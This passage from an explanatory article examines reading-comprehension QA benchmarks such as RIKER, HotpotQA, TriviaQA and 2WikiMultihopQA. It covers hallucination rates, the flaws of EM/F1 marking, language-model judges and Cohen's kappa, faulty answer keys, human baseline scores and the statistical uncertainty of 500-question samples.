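Roig tested 33 models on document collections of about 32,000 tokens. GLM-4.5, an open model from 2025, scored highest, at 94.7%. On collections of about 128,000 tokens, the best accuracy was 94.8% for questions about a single document and 80.8% for questions that required combining documents.

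Finding facts in a document and recognising when they are missing turned out to be different abilities. In a larger comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 correctly answered 95.1% and 96.7% of questions about facts in the documents. But when the information was missing, DeepSeek-V3.1 invented an answer to 17.3% of the questions and GLM-4.5 to 2.1%.

If one set of RIKER documents leaks into training data, researchers can generate another. Four separately generated sets gave similar results, with scores varying by only 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 and by 6.1 for a weaker model, so the particular names and numbers mattered little. But all four sets used the same types of document and question, so their agreement doesn't show that the test measures comprehension in general.

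The documents are also tidier than real ones, with no scanning errors, specialist jargon or conflicting accounts, and they cover only leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Roig presents success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. A system that can't answer from memory can still take other shortcuts. If a lease mentions only one monthly payment, a system can find the rent by looking for an amount of money.

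Newly written documents are more realistic than invented ones. *OKBench* and *LiveNewsBench* use recent news, which a model can't have read if it finished training earlier. But a model may still guess a predictable outcome from background knowledge, and the articles stop being new once developers train on them. Invented documents avoid both problems, but they test a narrower and more artificial kind of reading.

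### Background knowledge in human reading

One could object that a test without prior knowledge would not measure normal comprehension, since people also use what they already know when they read. The datasets require such knowledge too. A reader of 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, has to know what a grandchild is.

The objection is right about knowledge that helps a reader interpret the text. Someone who answers "Taiwan" from the altered passage needs to know what declaring war means, and someone who calculates a landlord's income from RIKER's leases needs to know what rent is. With invented documents, readers can still use this general knowledge, but they can't already know the answer. A person who already knows that Arthur Conan Doyle was born before Penelope Lively can answer HotpotQA's question about them without reading either paragraph, and that answer is no better evidence of reading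 than a model's answer from memory.

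## Marking rules, wrong answer keys and human scores

Most of the scores quoted so far are EM or F1, which compare words and ignore meaning. These measures suit early systems, which copied a few words from the text, much better than language models, which write their own answers, often in full sentences.

### Right and wrong answers with the same score

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give an example in which the key is "1995" and the answer is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". The answer is correct, but its EM is 0. The rules ignore "the", so the answer has seven words, one of which is in the key. Precision is 1/7 and recall is 1, which makes F1

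(2 × 1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25

A wrong answer can get a higher F1 than a correct one. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) includes a question about who wrote *The Taming of the Shrew*, with "William Shakespeare" and "Roma Gill" as accepted answers. "Roma Shakespeare" is wrong, but it shares one of its two words with each accepted answer, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. That F1 is twice that of the correct answer about Michael Jordan and the same as that of "W Shakespeare", which is also correct. All three answers score zero on EM.

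### Accepted aliases in TriviaQA

Joshi and colleagues reduced the problem of alternative names in TriviaQA by also accepting the aliases that Wikipedia lists for an answer, if that answer is the title of a Wikipedia article. The few answers that are not titles, mostly numbers and free phrases, have only one accepted form.

HotpotQA's answer key normally gives only one form of each answer. One question asks which Mexican and American film actress has Ethel Houbiers as her French voice. The key gives "Salma Hayek Pinault", so the ordinary name "Salma Hayek" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.8, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025).

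TriviaQA's aliases seem to bring word matching closer to human marks. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares the two for five systems. On TriviaQA, people gave scores up to 4.7 points higher, and the ranking stayed the same. On Natural Questions, a dataset of search-engine queries, they gave scores 5 to 20 points higher, and all five systems changed places. TriviaQA's extra clues may also contribute, since they leave fewer acceptable answers. Even with aliases, exact match marks an answer wrong if the correct name is inside a long sentence.

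### Marking the answers again by hand

Kamalloo and colleagues collected answers from twelve systems to 301 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third decided the 13.6% of cases where they disagreed. The table shows five of the systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, answered from memory, while the others searched Wikipedia.

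| System | EM | F1 | Marked by InstructGPT | Marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no solved examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 solved examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Without solved examples, InstructGPT had the lowest EM of the twelve systems. With them, it was still near the bottom by EM but ranked first by human judgment. Its lead over the next systems was only about eight questions, so first place is uncertain, but it clearly ranked much higher by human judgment than by EM. The solved examples raised InstructGPT's EM by 21 points and its human score by only 4, so most of the EM gain seems to have come from writing answers in the style of the key. This may also partly explain why GPT-3 improved on TriviaQA when given solved examples.

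People accepted 493 answers that EM had rejected. Half of these expressed the key's meaning in different words. Another fifth answered questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. Another 15% were either more or less precise than the key, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". In about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong.

One remedy is to write each answer key as a pattern that allows for variations. On 444 older questions with such keys, Kamalloo and colleagues found that pattern matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The scores still averaged about 10 points too low. Neither experiment used multi-hop questions, so the errors may differ in size on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA.

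### Language models as markers

Many researchers now mark answers by giving a language model the question, the key and the system's answer, and asking whether the answer is correct. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* uses GPT-5-mini to mark HotpotQA answers this way and cites a 2024 study in which a model's marks agreed with people's 98% of the time. That study is older than GPT-5-mini, so its result applies to a different model. Even with 98% agreement, a model would shift a system's score by two points if its errors were all too lenient or all too strict.

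Simple agreement can also look better than it is, because two markers who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two markers each accept 80% of the answers, they will agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

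In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), the open model Llama-3.1-70B reached a kappa of 0.93 with human markers when it judged GPT-3.5's answers on TriviaQA. Most of the judges also did well on HotpotQA, but GPT-3.5 as a judge reached only 0.76 and 0.71 on the answers of two other models. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests 54 models as judges on 1,994 items that three people had each marked. The average kappa between the people was 0.801, and 27 of the models agreed with them about that well or better. Another nine models gave marks that correlated strongly with the human ones but did not reach this level of agreement, which can happen if a judge is consistently too strict or too generous.

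Model judges are still usually better than word matching. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), the correlation with human marks was at most 0.451 for F1, while the lowest for a model judge was 0.653.

Their errors can still change a ranking. As a judge, InstructGPT ranked the version of itself that was given no solved examples first, although people scored three of the other eleven systems higher. Many of that version's answers were long and contained invented details. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it described a win by Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. Of 47 such answers that people rejected, InstructGPT accepted 30 and GPT-4 accepted nine. A smaller network trained to compare answers also preferred this version to the one given solved examples, so InstructGPT's mistake was not necessarily caused by a bias towards its own writing.

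The judges were also too strict. InstructGPT rejected 149 of the 493 correct answers that EM had marked wrong, and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both did almost as badly as EM when the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong. A model judge relies on the key, so replacing EM with a judge does little to correct for mistakes in the key.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

Vendrow and colleagues gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 questions (26%) as badly written and corrected the keys of another six (2.4%). For a question about the river in which a large African bovine bathes in the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve, the key is "Buffalo" instead of the Mwabvi river. Most of the faults in the reading datasets they checked were less blatant, with questions so open that it was hard to list every valid answer.

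The researchers then tested 24 models available in January 2025. On the 184 remaining questions, the models averaged about 2.3 errors each. Two versions of OpenAI's o1 and two of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none. Faults in the benchmark accounted for 91% of the models' apparent errors on the original 250 questions, even after GPT-4o had accepted equivalent wordings.

The 91% could be too high, because the researchers considered removing a question only if a model had failed it. If they removed a difficult but fair question, they treated a model's real mistake as a fault in the benchmark. They could also have missed faults, since they never inspected questions where every model gave the same wrong answer as the key. The 26% may not apply to HotpotQA as a whole, because the filter that selected its evaluation questions may have favoured faulty ones.

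Researchers have checked the other datasets in less detail and looked for different faults:

| Dataset | What they checked | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 1,000 development questions | 6.4% had no answer or no single answer in the article |
| TriviaQA | 100 development questions that BiDAF got wrong | 3 had a wrong key, and 3 had a key that left out a valid answer |
| HotpotQA | 250 evaluation questions | 6 had wrong keys and 66 were badly written |
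| 2WikiMultihopQA | 100 training questions | In 8, the text did not match the Wikidata fact |

A few wrong keys matter little when systems do badly, but a great deal when they do well. Let w be the share of wrong keys and e the share of the other questions that a system gets wrong. If the system never matches a wrong key, its apparent error rate is

w + e × (1 − w)

For w = 5%, this gives:

| Real error rate (e) | Apparent error rate | Share of apparent errors due to wrong keys |
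|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.0% | 12% |
| 3% | 7.9% | 64% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 84% |

The system in the bottom row makes a third as many real mistakes as the one above it, but scores only about 94 to the other's 92. Neither could score above 95 without matching some of the wrong answer keys. A system might match them because test items had leaked into its training data, or because the training questions contain the same kinds of mistake.

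### What the human scores measure

Benchmark papers usually compare systems with a human score, but each of these four papers measured it differently. TriviaQA's figures of 79.7% and 75.4% mostly reflect how often the documents contained enough evidence. The other three papers report F1:

| Score | Who answered | What the answers had to match | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Four English speakers | Crowdworkers' highlighted answers | 1,000 | 69.4 |
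| HotpotQA, human | The original question writers | The closest answer from at least three other workers | 1,000 | 91.4 |
| HotpotQA, upper bound | Each worker in turn | The closest answer from any other worker | 1,000 | 98.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, average | Three graduate students | The answer key | 100 | 82.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, upper bound | The best of the three on each question | The answer key | 100 | 91.8 |

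Human scores on NewsQA are low partly because two readers can understand a sentence equally well but highlight different parts of it as the answer. About 18% of the answers are clauses and 22% are common noun phrases. The four readers tested scored 69.4 F1 and only 46.5 EM. Trischler and colleagues also tested the same people on SQuAD, where they scored 80.7 F1. SQuAD's builders had reported 90.5 with a different method, so changing the method and the people changed the human score on a single dataset by about 10 points. A system that scores above 69.4 F1 on NewsQA matches the crowdworkers' highlighting better than four new readers did, but it may have learned how the crowdworkers highlight from the training examples.

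On HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues treated the question writers' answers as the human predictions. Those answers are also the dataset's answer key, so the human score of 91.4 measures how well other workers agreed with the key, not how well a new reader answers the questions. The scoring is also more lenient than it is for systems, because a question writer needs to match only one of several workers' answers, while a system has to match a single key. When MuSiQue's builders ran their own test, crowdworkers scored 84.5 on HotpotQA.

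The upper bound of 98.8 is more lenient still, because any two workers who agree earn full marks. Suppose that four workers each answer correctly 70% of the time, independently, and that their wrong answers never coincide. The chance that at least two of them agree is

1 − 0.3⁴ − 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.92

These workers would have an upper bound of 92, although each one is right only 70% of the time. Two workers who made the same mistake would also get full marks. Agreement was much lower when the workers also had to choose the same supporting facts. The question writers' joint exact match (EM) score was 52.3, and even the upper bound for joint EM was 84.6.

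Ho and colleagues compare their upper bound of 91.8 with HotpotQA's 98.8, but the two were calculated under different rules. If a key in 2WikiMultihopQA is wrong, every student who answers correctly loses the mark, whereas HotpotQA's workers needed only to agree with one another. The upper bound for EM was 91.0, so on nine of the 100 questions no student gave the exact answer in the key. A system that scores above 82.3 does better than the average student. To beat 91.8, it would probably have to match some keys that all three students missed, and some of those keys may be wrong or lack support in the text. The human average is uncertain by several points because it comes from only 100 questions.

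### How much 500 questions can show

Running a large language model over a whole test set is expensive, so researchers often use a sample. Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *KGCaRe*, tested several methods on 500 of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between random samples. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

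At 60% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction, from 56% to 64%. F1 has a similar or slightly smaller standard error because partial marks vary less than all-or-nothing ones.

A comparison of two systems is more precise if both answer the same questions, because an easy or hard sample then affects both. If the systems are about equally accurate, the standard error of the gap between their scores is close to √(d / n), where d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right and n is the number of questions. The table gives the smallest gap that passes the usual 95% test at about 60% accuracy.

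| Questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed, different questions | Gap needed, same questions, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 7,405 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With GPT-4o, Verma and colleagues' method scored 80.2 F1 and the next best method scored 73.4, a gap large enough to trust. With Mistral, a small open model, the scores were 53.5 and 51.2. That gap is too small to trust on its own, but the method also came first with the other three models, which makes a real advantage more likely. With GPT-3.5, two of the older methods differed by 0.05 points, less than the value of one question, so the difference isn't evidence that either is better.

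These calculations account only for the choice of questions. A language model's answers can also change from one run to the next. Researchers who try many methods and report the best one also tend to overstate its advantage.

Results for particular types of question are much less certain. The sample of 500 has only 25 yes/no questions, so each is worth 4 points. With GPT-3.5, a standard search method scored 96 on them and Verma and colleagues' method scored 88, a difference of two questions. Another method, Think-on-Graph, scored zero with two of the four models. The researchers found that these models had written long answers without the word "yes" or "no", so the zeros don't measure how many questions they answered correctly.
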